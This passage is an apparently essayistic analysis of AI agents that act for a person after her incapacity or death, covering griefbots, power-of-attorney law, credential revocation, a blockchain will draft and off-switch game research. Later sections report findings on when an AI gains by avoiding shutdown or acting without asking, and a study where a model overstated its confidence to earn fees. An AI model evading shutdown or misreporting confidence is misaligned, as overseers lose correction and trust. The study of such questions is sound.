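If a company rewrites entry 40, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one will no longer match. Someone outside the company, such as the *executor* who is legally responsible for settling the estate, must keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. Otherwise the company could edit the entry and recalculate the whole chain. Each entry should contain the request, the answer, the passages used and the model version. The log would then prove that the agent refused the sailing course and on what grounds, but not that Marta would have refused.

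People who knew Marta may know things about her that no archive contains, as when her daughter Ana remembers that Marta thought boats were a waste of money. Relatives are not very good at predicting new decisions, so if Ana disagrees with one the agent makes, that is weak evidence that the agent is wrong. She should be more reliable about events she witnessed and phrases she heard for decades. Two 2026 studies of people talking to griefbots suggest that this reliability depends on the kind of error she is looking for and how long she has been using the bot.

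### What mourners notice

Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder studied 16 participants aged 22 to 50, ten of whom chose to talk to a grandparent. The deaths had happened anywhere from less than a year to more than 20 years earlier. Each participant chatted by text with a first-person version of the dead person and with a third-person narrator, for about 20 minutes each and in random order, and then compared the two.

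Most participants preferred the first-person version. CU Boulder's own account, *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, says they preferred it "across the board", but the paper gives exceptions. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the narrator because it felt less like an impersonation. Another thought the narrator was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people and not with them. The participant had never told the researchers about this habit, so the resemblance was accidental. A bot can evidently seem true to life without having captured anything about the person.

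The participants preferred emotional fit to factual accuracy, as their reactions to small details of style showed. One bot got the background of a man's stepfather right but called the man "champ", which his stepfather would never have done. He could not get back into the conversation, and according to CU Boulder he nearly ended the session. A woman noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother didn't use, though she chose to overlook them. Another complained that the replies were too long and dry, more like emails than texts. The researchers also saw people take breaks or change the subject to restore the illusion after a reply disturbed it.

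In an audit, relatives may therefore reject an agent that gets Marta's finances right but her greeting wrong, and accept one that sounds like her but misstates what she wanted done with her money. Each bot in the study also relied on the participant's own description, so even a careful reviewer could confirm only that it matched the participant's idea of the dead person.

The study can't show how many factual errors people miss, because the researchers did not score the replies against any record. It also covered only single sessions, and the replies took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive because of the human operator. All 16 participants said they would use such a bot again, according to CU Boulder, but almost all feared what it might do to grieving relatives.

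Li and Lan, at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people with much more experience of griefbots. The interviewees had used them for between one month and two years, half of them for at least seven months. The interviews lasted 40 minutes to an hour and covered how people built the bots, how they mourned with them and what happened to their memories.

Li and Lan describe a gradual change in users' memories that begins with reinforcement. The bot keeps returning to the memories users entered, so these grow stronger than the ones they left out. A 19-year-old said her memories of her grandmother were vague until conversations with the bot deepened them. Users also come to idealise the dead person, like the woman who was forgetting her father's stern side. Later they bring the bot into their present lives, and it produces new material that mixes with what they remember. One young man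 showed his grandfather's bot new photographs of his village and felt the relationship was continuing.

Some users also explained away the bot's mistakes. When a bot imitating one man's uncle forgot things, the man attributed it to his uncle's age. If he had been auditing the bot, he would have mistaken a software fault for a faithful portrayal. But illogical answers and obvious memory errors could also remind people that they were talking to software, so they still noticed some mistakes after long use.

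The interviews are good evidence that these things can happen, but they don't reliably show how often. Li and Lan recruited on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, and their interviewees were generally positive about the bots. The study had no comparison group. It also had no record of what interviewees remembered before using the bots, so its account of how memories changed relies on the people whose memories may have changed.

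### Mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this danger *mnemonic distortion* in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (November 2026). It happens when a bot's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of a user's memory of that person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument.

Some of a griefbot's replies reflect the dead person and others are made up. Both come through the same interface, in the same voice and with the same apparent personality, so the user struggles to tell them apart. Ward calls this *boundary conflation*. Because the user recognises some of what the bot says, she also trusts the parts she can't check. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well, in which some of the unfamiliar passages are invented but unmarked. The reader believes them because the familiar passages are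 accurate.

Ward thinks griefbot users are especially vulnerable because people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, they treat a source that responds as more capable than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their judgment. Even someone who wants only a feeling of closeness will, after asking a simulated father about today's news, come away with a belief about what he would have thought.

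One reply is that users know they are pretending. Buben attributes this view to the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, who point out that many bereaved people hold imaginary conversations with the dead anyway. Knowing that the bot is a fiction should stop a user from mistaking it for her grandmother, but it protects her less from false details, just as readers can pick up a wrong date from a novel. An imaginary conversation also differs from one with a bot because the mourner supplies both sides.

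In a thought experiment reported by ScienceBlog, Osler also describes how a chatbot could create a false memory. A man with Alzheimer's relies on a chatbot to recall his favourite places in New York. It lists a museum that doesn't exist, and he comes to remember visiting it, especially if the chatbot also produces a picture of him there. Osler adds that the error can start with the user, when the chatbot affirms a false belief and builds on it. A chatbot could do the same for a daughter who gradually recasts her father as a gentler man than he was.

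Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped slight misinformation into conversations. Users formed more false memories and recalled less of the correct information. Because the researchers planted the errors deliberately, the result supports Ward's claim that such errors can stay in memory, but not any estimate of how often griefbots make such errors. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus warns in García Dalmau's *Elizabeth Loftus* (2026) that emotion does not guarantee authenticity, so users cannot rely on how moving a memory feels.

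Ward does not think that distortion is inevitable, and says that the risk depends on how companies design the bots.

### Relatives as auditors

If Ward is right, relatives who use a griefbot become worse at auditing it. Suppose the bot makes 1,000 factual claims about Marta, of which 100 are false. Ana remembers enough to spot 70 of the false ones, and she approves the other 930 claims. After a year of conversations with the bot, she remembers half of the false claims as true, including 35 of the 70 she would once have caught, so she now approves 965. An auditor who looked only at her ratings would see approval rise from 93% to 96.5% and think the bot had improved, although it has been 90% accurate throughout.

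Asking more relatives helps only if their memories are independent. Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus (2008), in *From Individual Memories to Oral History*, discuss how one person's memory errors can become part of a shared account of the past. For example, Ana might repeat one of the bot's stories at dinner, and a year later her brother, who has never used the bot, might confirm the story in good faith.

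The main counter-argument is that human memories change anyway, so a bot has no fixed record to corrupt. *Why you've probably never had a single accurate memory in your life* (Jarrett, 2026) describes how the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had volunteers retell a Native American story over weeks and months in the 1930s. Their versions became less supernatural and more like a conventional Western tale. In a more recent experiment, people who misplaced an object against a new background kept remembering it in the wrong position, even when they saw the original background again. Recalling a memory makes it open to change, and the person then stores the altered version. Families also remember together, and the philosopher Pii Telakivi argues that conversational AI can be a "quasi-social" partner in that process.

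Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive and that a sibling's version of events can change one's own. The counter-argument shows that a relative who has never used a griefbot is also a fallible witness, but it is less successful as a defence of the bot. Ana's brother may misremember a windy afternoon, but unlike the bot, he could have been there. If he and Ana make independent mistakes, their accounts will often conflict, which alerts an auditor. If both talk to the same bot, they may adopt the same mistake and agree about it.

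Reconstructive memory is also a reason to want some kinds of bot. Bartlett's volunteers had to rely on memory, and rereading the original story would have corrected them. A bot that returned Marta's dated letters word for word could correct her family's memories in the same way, and might make them better reviewers. Researchers could test whether griefbots make memories worse overall by recording what mourners remember, giving some of them a bot, and six months later comparing both groups' memories with their original accounts.

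In the meantime, an executor could write down what relatives remember before any of them uses the agent, and store the dated statements in the tamper-evident log. At least one reviewer should have no contact with the agent. The executor could also measure how well reviewers spot errors by mixing 20 claims known to be false into a batch of the agent's answers. If Ana catches only five of them, her approval of the agent's answers is weak evidence that they are accurate. The executor would need to tell her beforehand that the batch contains planted errors, and afterwards which ones they were, or the test could itself give her false memories.

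## When the agent's authority begins and ends

Marta's agent could predict her decisions perfectly and still have no right to carry them out. Its authority to spend her money can change when she signs a document, has a stroke, recovers or dies. American law has detailed rules for these events, but lawmakers wrote them for human agents, who usually find out if the person they work for dies.

### Powers of attorney

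A *power of attorney* is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for her. Each US state has its own power of attorney law, and many have based theirs on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute drafted by NCCUSL, a national body of lawyers. The Act covers property and business but not health care, which other laws cover.

| Kind of power | When it begins | If the principal loses capacity | When the principal dies |
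|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On signing | Ends | Ends |
| Durable | On signing | Continues | Ends |
| Springing | On a date or event the principal chose, often her incapacity | Begins or continues, if durable | Ends |

Under the previous model law, a power of attorney was durable only if it said so. The 2006 Act makes durability the default, on the assumption that most people want to avoid having a court appoint a guardian. If Marta signed a power under the Act and later had a stroke, her agent could go on paying her bills. But she might no longer be able to revoke the power, because that takes mental capacity. If a court appointed someone to manage her property, the agent would have to answer to that person too, but would normally keep the authority unless the court limited it.

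The Act's broad definition of incapacity covers people who can't manage their affairs because they can't take in information or make or communicate decisions, even with technological help. It also covers people who are missing, in detention, or outside the United States and unable to return. A durable power can therefore cover some cases of lost contact as well as illness.

Somebody has to confirm in writing that a springing power's triggering event has happened. Marta can name that person in the document. If she names nobody and the trigger is her incapacity, a doctor or psychologist can certify that she is impaired, and a lawyer, judge or suitable official can certify that she is missing or detained.

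The drafters prefer powers that start immediately, reasoning that anyone Marta would trust with her money later should be trustworthy enough to have access now. In a survey they cite, 61% of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, and 23% said their clients preferred "springing" powers, which start later. If the agent is software, starting early lets Marta watch how it behaves but also gives thieves more years to steal its access.

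### Death and the executor

Section 110 of the model Uniform Power of Attorney Act ends every power of attorney when the principal dies. Michigan's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), in force since July 2024, contains the same rule. According to the New York City Bar Association's *Ending Your Power Of Attorney*, the executor named in the will then takes control of the dead person's assets and affairs. A court usually has to confirm the executor first, so there may be a period when nobody has clear authority over the accounts.

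A power of attorney can't authorise an agentic will, because it ends at death, when the agentic will is meant to take effect. If Marta wants software to pay her grandchildren's fees after her death, she needs another legal arrangement, such as a trust whose human or corporate trustee uses the software.

The law protects people who act before they hear of the death. If Marta dies at nine and her agent pays a bill at ten, honestly and without knowing, the payment binds her estate. A payee who doesn't know of the death is also protected, even if the agent knows, because the agent still has *apparent authority*, meaning that outsiders can reasonably believe the agent may act.

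Cases where the principal dies before the agent finishes a task are harder. Eugene Capuzzi, a Michigan doctor, had willed his shares in a partnership to his three children equally. Days before his death in August 1998, he told his son Michael, who held his durable power of attorney, to transfer them to the two sons only. Michael instructed the partnership on the 10th and 11th, and his father died on the 14th. On the 19th the partnership refused to make the transfer because the power had ended.

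Cavanagh (2004) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court in *In re Estate of Eugene T. Capuzzi, M.D* that the transfer was still valid because Michael had done everything an agent needed to do while his father was alive. If the partnership had still needed a form from him, the transaction would have stopped, whatever his father had wanted. By that test, an AI agent has probably finished its part if it sent a complete payment order before Marta's death, but not if it still has to prove its authority to the bank.

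### Software in the role of agent

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. The Act's definition of "person" includes companies and other legal entities, but software is neither. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that software can't be a legal agent because it can't make agreements, own property or lose a licence. It suggests that the most plausible legal agent is the company that provides the software, which would take full responsibility for what the software does. Courts may well resist attempts to shift the blame to the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

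Making the company the agent solves only part of the problem. A human agent must put the principal's interests first, but the companies that train, host and adapt a model all influence what it does, and their rules can override the user's instructions. Providers can also use their terms of service to limit what customers may claim. A customer can at least complain or leave, but Marta can't do either once she is unconscious.

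The rule about ignorance also becomes hard to apply. Suppose Ana emails the agent that her mother has died, and the agent pays a bill an hour later, before any employee has read the email. It is unclear whether the company had "actual knowledge" of the death, a term the Act's definitions don't cover. If unread messages never counted as knowledge, a company might have a reason not to look for news of its customers' deaths.

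A simpler arrangement is to appoint Ana as the legal agent and let her use the software as a tool. The rules on knowledge, liability and termination then apply to her in the ordinary way. But this requires a living person willing to take responsibility, and people with no close relatives may have to pay a professional.

### Access that outlives authority

A bank's computer checks whether a login is valid, so Marta's login still works the day after she dies. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not that anyone validly gave it legal authority.

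In June 2025, the social media account of Gerry Connolly, a congressman who had died, promoted a candidate for his seat. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026) cites this as an example of what can happen when people share their credentials. It recommends giving a delegate separate credentials that show they are acting on the owner's behalf. Apple does this for the "legacy contacts" its users choose, who can access some of a dead user's data but not the stored passwords.

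Giving an agent its own credentials makes it easier to identify, but not necessarily easier to stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes revoking an agent's access as harder than removing a human employee's. Its reasons for revoking access include a finished task, a leaked credential and a changed model. A technical system might detect any of these, but it is much less likely to detect the death of the agent's owner.

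*Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that revocation cancel live credentials and stop pending automated actions. Stopping pending actions is difficult. Suppose Marta's executor revokes the agent's access token, receives confirmation that its task is cancelled, and sees that the program has closed. If a bookseller's system has already accepted an order from the agent, the purchase still goes through the next day.

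*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to close such gaps. The system first retires the original authorisation, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every outside service that could still act then installs a "fence" that blocks anything depending on that authorisation. In the paper's tests, which used no real outside services, a scheduled action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only retired the authorisation, but it failed when the system retired the authorisation and installed the fence.

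The method also avoids cutting off too much. If Ana uses the same payment service under her own authorisation, her payments can continue. When a service can't show whether it still holds work from the old agent, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to a success. This result is accurate but awkward for an executor, because many services won't be able to provide a clearer one. The method also doesn't reverse payments that have already gone through.

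### Proving death and incapacity

None of this helps until somebody tells the system that Marta has died. A living person can prove she is alive with one digital signature, but Hu and Long point out that only other people can testify to a death. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) lists the states as the agency's main source of death reports, followed by relatives, funeral homes, federal agencies and banks as other sources.

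Death reports are mostly right. According to Social Security OIG's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026), about 5.6 million death records were posted in 2025, and the agency later found 12,504 of them to be wrong, or about one in 450. Some errors came from staff typing the wrong Social Security number, and others from mistaken reports by relatives, banks or other agencies. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the count includes only the errors the agency has found.

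A private agent can't just look up whether the person it acts for has died. Flanagan and colleagues found no widely adopted system that ties delegated access to death or incapacity. Developers have no standard way to ask whether someone has died, or to withdraw the answer if it was wrong. Even an official death notice may have to be reversed, because some people fake their deaths and some missing people turn up after a court has declared them dead.

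Incapacity is even harder to verify. It can come on gradually, fluctuate and end, and a person may be able to choose her lunch but not understand the sale of her house. Software might detect that Marta has stopped answering messages, but she could be in a coma, be on a long walk or have decided to stop using the software. A doctor's written finding is much better evidence, though it may be out of date within weeks if she recovers.

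### The ERC-10001 draft

Hu and Long's *ERC-10001* is a proposal for activating an agentic will without relying on any one official. It is written like a technical standard for Ethereum, a large public blockchain. It is speculative design, not a deployed system, and the four standards it builds on are themselves drafts. If Marta used it, activation would work like this:

1. Someone claims that Marta has died and puts up a bond, which is money they lose if she proves to be alive.
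2. The system adds up the evidence, using weights and a threshold that Marta set in her will. Evidence could come from a public registry, from witnesses she named, or from her failure to answer regular check-ins, which counts for more the longer it lasts.
3. A challenge window opens. The stronger the evidence, the shorter the window.
4. Any authenticated sign of life from Marta defeats every claim, and the claimant loses the bond.
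5. If the claim survives, it becomes final. Her will can no longer change, her treasury passes to the agent, and the agent starts work.

Marta could also specify which kind of death counts, such as brain death or a legal declaration. If she is incapacitated but alive, guardians can suspend the process. Suspending it keeps the agent from starting too early but doesn't give anyone authority to pay her bills, so she would still need a durable power of attorney.

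The bond deters false claims only if it is large enough. Suppose a relative expects to gain £40,000 once the agent starts paying out, and thinks there is a 20% chance that Marta, who is still alive, will miss the challenge window. The expected gain from a false claim is £8,000, and the relative has an 80% chance of losing the bond, so the claim is unprofitable on average if the bond exceeds £10,000. But a bond of that size could also deter an honest relative who has no savings.

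The veto is the best part of the design because it gives a living person's word priority over any amount of evidence that she is dead. Its weakness is that it must be authenticated with cryptographic keys. If Marta has lost hers, she can't veto the claim even if she is standing in front of her family. A thief who has them can keep sending signs of life after her death and prevent the agent from ever starting.

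Hu and Long admit several other failures. Money released on a death gives someone a reason to cause it, and the protocol reduces that incentive without removing it. The system can flag signs that someone is forcing Marta to check in, but it can't prevent the coercion. People who disappear but are still alive will eventually be declared dead. The draft's core functions let people create, revise and revoke a will, attest a death, and activate, fund or terminate the agent, but none of them returns the treasury to someone who comes back.

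### A false declaration and a late one

A challenge window reduces the risk of declaring a living person dead, but it delays help when the person has died. A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth it.

Assume that activating Marta's agent while she is alive would cost her £60,000 in payments she can't recover. If she is dead, each day of delay costs her grandchildren £20 in late fees and interest. The choice is between activating the agent at once and waiting 30 days.

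If there is an official record of Marta's death, the American error rate suggests a 0.22% chance that she is alive. If she is alive, she would probably see the notice and object, and we assume a 95% chance of that. If the only evidence is three months of missed check-ins, we assume a 30% chance that she is alive and only a 50% chance that she would object in time, since she is already hard to reach. All these numbers except the American error rate are invented.

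| Evidence | Expected loss if the agent starts at once | Expected loss after waiting 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Official death record | 0.0022 × £60,000 = £132 | £7 from false activation + £599 from delay = £606 |
| Three months of silence | 0.3 × £60,000 = £18,000 | £9,000 from false activation + £420 from delay = £9,420 |

On these assumptions, waiting is a poor choice when the agent has an official record and a very good one when its only evidence is silence. This supports the draft's rule that stronger evidence should shorten the waiting period. If silence is still the only evidence after the wait, the expected loss from false activation is £9,000, so the agent should look for better evidence.

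The answer also depends on how much the agent controls. If false activation would cost Marta £300,000, waiting becomes slightly cheaper even with the official record, at £632 against £660. Delay can also do sudden damage. If Leo's university will withdraw him on day 20 for unpaid fees, he could lose his place during a 30-day wait.

It would therefore make sense to require stronger evidence of death for some actions than for others. Marta would want Leo's fees for one term paid even if she were alive, so the agent could pay them on modest evidence, provided she had authorised it to act before her death was certain. Selling her house or locking her will should require much stronger evidence. ERC-10001 can't make this distinction because a single activation both releases the treasury and makes the will permanent.

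### Expiry

An expiry date limits how long an agent can act by mistake, without anyone having to detect a death. If Marta must renew the agent's access every 30 days, its credentials stop working within 30 days of her last renewal. But Zhu and Wang note that work another service has already accepted may still go ahead.

Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a power of attorney doesn't lapse just because time has passed, unless the document sets an end date. That may be reasonable when the agent is a daughter, who will probably notice that her mother has died, but it is a risky default for software.

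A renewal rule also cuts off the agent when Marta is in a coma and needs it most. One solution is to let Ana renew the agent's access once a doctor certifies that Marta is incapacitated. Another is to have some permissions expire sooner than others, so that the agent's permission to sell investments expires after a month of silence while its permission to pay the heating bill lasts a year.

ERC-10001, by contrast, is designed to keep the agent running indefinitely. Each period, the agent may spend no more than its investments earn. As income falls, it goes from full operation to memorial activities only, then to just maintaining its archive, and finally to dormancy until someone adds funds. The spending limit is sensible but expensive. At a 3% return, one grandchild's £8,000 a year would require a fund of about £267,000, and the rule includes no check on whether the work is still worth doing.

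### Existing limits on control by the dead

The law has long restricted how far the dead can control property. Lawyers often call this control the *dead hand*. The *rule against perpetuities* limits how long someone can leave the ownership of property unsettled. In its traditional form, a gift is void unless it is certain from the start that the right to it will either become settled or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect.

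Suppose Marta leaves her savings to "the first of my descendants to become a doctor". That could be someone born long after everyone now alive has died, so under the traditional rule the gift fails at once. If she leaves the savings to the first of her living grandchildren to become a doctor, the gift is valid, because any grandchild who qualifies must do so within their own lifetime.

The rule against perpetuities limits AI agents less than it may appear to. Many US states have lengthened the rule's time limit or abolished it for some trusts, and it largely exempts charities. The rule also applies only to property rights, so it wouldn't stop an agent from sending Marta's descendants birthday messages for 300 years.

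A court can also redirect a charitable trust's money to a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible, impractical or unlawful. This doctrine is called *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". After the American Civil War, a Massachusetts court applied it to a bequest for campaigning against slavery, which the country had just abolished, and directed the money to the education of freed slaves.

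Marta's fund for her own grandchildren is not a charity, so cy pres wouldn't apply. But courts can often modify a private trust when circumstances its founder didn't foresee would defeat its purpose. If £8,000 no longer covered a term's fees in 2050, the trustee could ask a court to raise the limit. The court would still have to consider what Marta was trying to achieve, but it could change the limit to serve that aim.

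### Agents that no custodian can override

Under ERC-10001, no relative, company or court could rewrite the will after activation. Every earlier arrangement has a real weakness, because the dead have to trust the living, and Hu and Long present this rule as a response to it. Max Brod refused to burn Kafka's papers. Heirs who promised to look after an artist's work die or lose interest, and a company can shut down a griefbot because nobody is paying for the server. Marta's own son gambled away money meant for his children, and if he could override the agent, he might do it again.

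The case for limiting courts' power to override the agent is probably strongest when the person has reason to fear the authorities as well as her relatives. A dissident might want an agent to publish her archive after her death in a country whose courts would order it to stop. A rule that lets any court override the agent would defeat her purpose.

The objection is that people who can disobey the dead can also correct the mistakes the dead made. Hu and Long concede that if an unchangeable will begins to harm the living, nobody can reform it. Suppose Marta had told her agent to support a particular boarding school forever, and 30 years later the police found that its staff were abusing children. A human trustee could stop paying that day and ask a court to change the purpose of the trust. An agent bound by Marta's original instructions might keep paying, even if everyone who had known her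 was certain she would have been horrified.

ERC-10001 allows an agent to be terminated only with proof that a body Marta approved in her will has agreed. This could be a group of descendants who must sign together, a court or a community vote. ERC-10001 has no master key that would let a company or programmer shut the agent down.

This rule is better than having no way to end the agent, but it has two serious gaps. First, the descendants who hold the keys may lose them or die, and then the agent could outlast everyone able to stop it. Second, the will is unchangeable, so the only remedy is to end the agent. Her descendants couldn't correct the £8,000 limit or remove the abusive school, so they would have to choose between a harmful instruction and no education fund at all.

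A court that Marta hadn't named could still order people to stop dealing with the agent. An exchange or a school might obey, but the order wouldn't change the code. Even the blockchain depends on people to keep running it. Hu and Long describe it as unstoppable in practice but "contingent in principle".

Permanent instructions are easier to defend for a single act than for a continuing power. Once the dissident's archive is public, the agent has nothing left to decide. Marta's education fund might make thousands of payments to people and institutions she never knew, and each payment is another chance for her instructions to have an effect she didn't intend.

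## Deciding without being able to ask

Suppose Marta is in a coma, and Leo's university offers him a place on a summer course that her clauses don't cover. The fee is due on Friday. Asking Marta would be best, but she can't answer. The agent can pay the fee, wait in case she wakes up, or refer the question to her daughter Ana.

Current personal agents rely heavily on being able to ask their users. According to *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), Muse asks permission before it sends messages or makes purchases, and OpenAI's dots bring decisions that need human judgment back to the user. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds, so the agent would stay suspended indefinitely if that authority were dead.

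### When to act

Let B be the gain if Marta would have wanted the payment, L the loss if she wouldn't, and *p* the probability that she would. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting is

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × L

which is above zero only if

*p* > L ÷ (L + B)

If the university refunds most of the fee until the course starts, the family can undo a wrong payment at some cost and trouble. With B = 1 and L = 4, the agent should pay only if it is more than 80% sure (4 ÷ 5). If it could raise the money only by selling her late husband's piano, nobody could undo the mistake. With B = 1 and L = 20, it would need to be more than 95% sure (20 ÷ 21).

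Doctors have long had the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer derived it for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, when no further diagnostic information is available. The original model took no explicit account of how the patient weighs benefits against harms. Marta's agent should account for this by setting B and L according to how much she would mind each outcome. If she hated wasting money twice as much as the agent assumed, L would be 8 and the threshold for the refundable fee would rise to 89%.

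Doing nothing can also cause harm, and that harm increases B, because B is the difference between acting and not acting when acting is right. If Leo would fail his degree without the course, B might be 10, and the threshold for selling the piano would fall to 67% (20 ÷ 30).

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Predictors of medical choices have mostly been right roughly 70% to 80% of the time, so a prediction alone would rarely justify even the refundable payment. The agent's stated confidence may mislead. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of success on each task, in a game where it earned a fee whenever a user delegated the task to it. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. A company that charges for each transaction could give Marta's agent a similar incentive. Marta's sealed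 test decisions are a better source for *p*. If the agent matched only 80 of the 100 decisions on which it reported 95% confidence, *p* is about 80% when it next reports 95%.

### What asking was worth

In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked out how being able to ask the user changes the rule for when an assistant should act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes his assistant LookOut, which estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between.

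For the refundable fee, suppose that interrupting Marta reduces the payoff by 0.1 and that she always knows what she wants. Asking is then worth *p* − 0.1. The agent should do nothing if it is less than 10% sure, ask if it is between 10% and 97.5% sure, and pay without asking if it is more than 97.5% sure.

When Marta can't answer, the agent must either pay or do nothing in cases where it would have asked her. It now does nothing when it is 70% sure and pays when it is 90% sure. The rule therefore makes the agent bolder in some cases because she is away, which is uncomfortable because she also can't catch its mistakes. Part of the answer is that L should be higher in her absence. She might have noticed a wrong payment the next day, but if nobody looks until the refund deadline has passed, the payment can't be reversed.

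If the principal may come back, the agent can wait and ask. When the agent is 85% sure about the fee, paying at once has an expected loss of 0.6 (0.15 × 4). If Marta will wake up in time to answer, waiting is better as long as the loss from the delay is less than 0.6. After her death, waiting can only produce other evidence, such as a letter in a drawer.

### When referral wins

Ana can answer, but she is sometimes wrong about what her mother would want. If her error rate is *e*, she approves a payment Marta would have wanted with probability 1 − *e*, and approves one Marta wouldn't have wanted with probability *e*. Ignoring the cost of Ana's time,

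value of referral = *p* × (1 − *e*) × B − (1 − *p*) × *e* × L

The agent should refer when this is above both zero and the value of acting alone. The table uses an error rate of 32%, based on the 68% accuracy commonly given for surrogates, and a rate of 10% for someone who knows Marta unusually well.

| Who can answer | Refundable fee (L = 4) | Selling the piano (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Act above 80% | Act above 95% |
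| A proxy who is wrong 32% of the time | Refer from 65% to 89%, act above that | Refer from 90% to 98%, act above that |
| A proxy who is wrong 10% of the time | Refer from 31% to 97%, act above that | Refer from 69% to 99%, act above that |

Even the less accurate proxy helps when the agent is moderately sure. At 85%, paying the fee without asking is worth 0.25, and referring the decision to this proxy is worth 0.39. Referring the piano sale to the same proxy raises its value from −2.15 to −0.38, which is still negative. The agent should therefore leave the piano where it is and not assume that a relative's approval makes the sale safe.

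The calculation assumes that Ana's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If she reads its recommendation and agrees because it sounds sensible, as some participants in Sim and colleagues' study may have done, her approval adds little. The agent should show her the evidence and get her answer before it gives its own.

### The off-switch game without its human

According to an influential argument, an AI agent will accept human control if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human stops only actions that are bad for her. The paper proves that deferring to such a human is never worse than the robot's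 other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bad bookings.

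The argument holds only if the human responds and her response depends on what is good for her. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which generalises the model, recovers the original only if the human always chooses to oversee. If Alice is dead, proposing the hotel and waiting is worth nothing, while booking it is still worth 10. Rob is as uncertain as before, but his uncertainty is no longer a reason to wait, because nobody can resolve it. He also gains nothing by keeping an off switch that no informed person can press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this more generally with the example of a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning. If the robot can't learn anything about the human's preferences from a shutdown, deferring is never better than choosing the option it expects to be best.

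A stand-in can say no to the agent and supply some of the missing information, but can't fully replace the principal. The human in the original off-switch game knows her own utility by definition, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, but Alice's brother has to guess Alice's.

An agent can lose its reason to defer if the person it asks is wrong too often. Neth considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5, so if she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. For the less confident Rob, the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%. A surrogate who is wrong 32% of the time is just over that limit, so even the less confident Rob would do slightly better to book without asking a typical relative.

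The case for giving relatives an off switch is stronger if people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error. They also accept that some people shouldn't have the switch, such as a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. Relatives are more capable than a toddler, but their record on life-support decisions suggests that they make plenty of mistakes when the stakes are high.

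Ana also probably knows less than the agent about Marta's affairs, because the agent has read 20 years of emails. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the human sees less than the AI, the best policy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information never lowers the expected payoff, but a limited channel of communication can make the AI defer less. Sending Ana a short summary therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will defer to her.

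All this is a good reason to have the agent obey a stand-in's "stop" as a fixed rule. If it obeys only when it calculates that obeying is better, its decision depends on its initial beliefs about Marta, which she can no longer correct.

### Agents that judge cautiously and act boldly

Agents often don't ask even when someone is available to answer. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

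The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs, each designed to vary one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared from a Downloads folder. In one version, the agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. In the other, the agent proposes deleting it permanently.

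Models acted less often when the user hadn't requested the action, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These last two results are less certain, because 13 of the 24 pairs behind them also differed in some other way. The pairs are still more informative than overall agreement with human labels, because a crude keyword rule agreed with the three annotators more often than eight of the ten models did but changed its answer in only nine of the 48 pairs.

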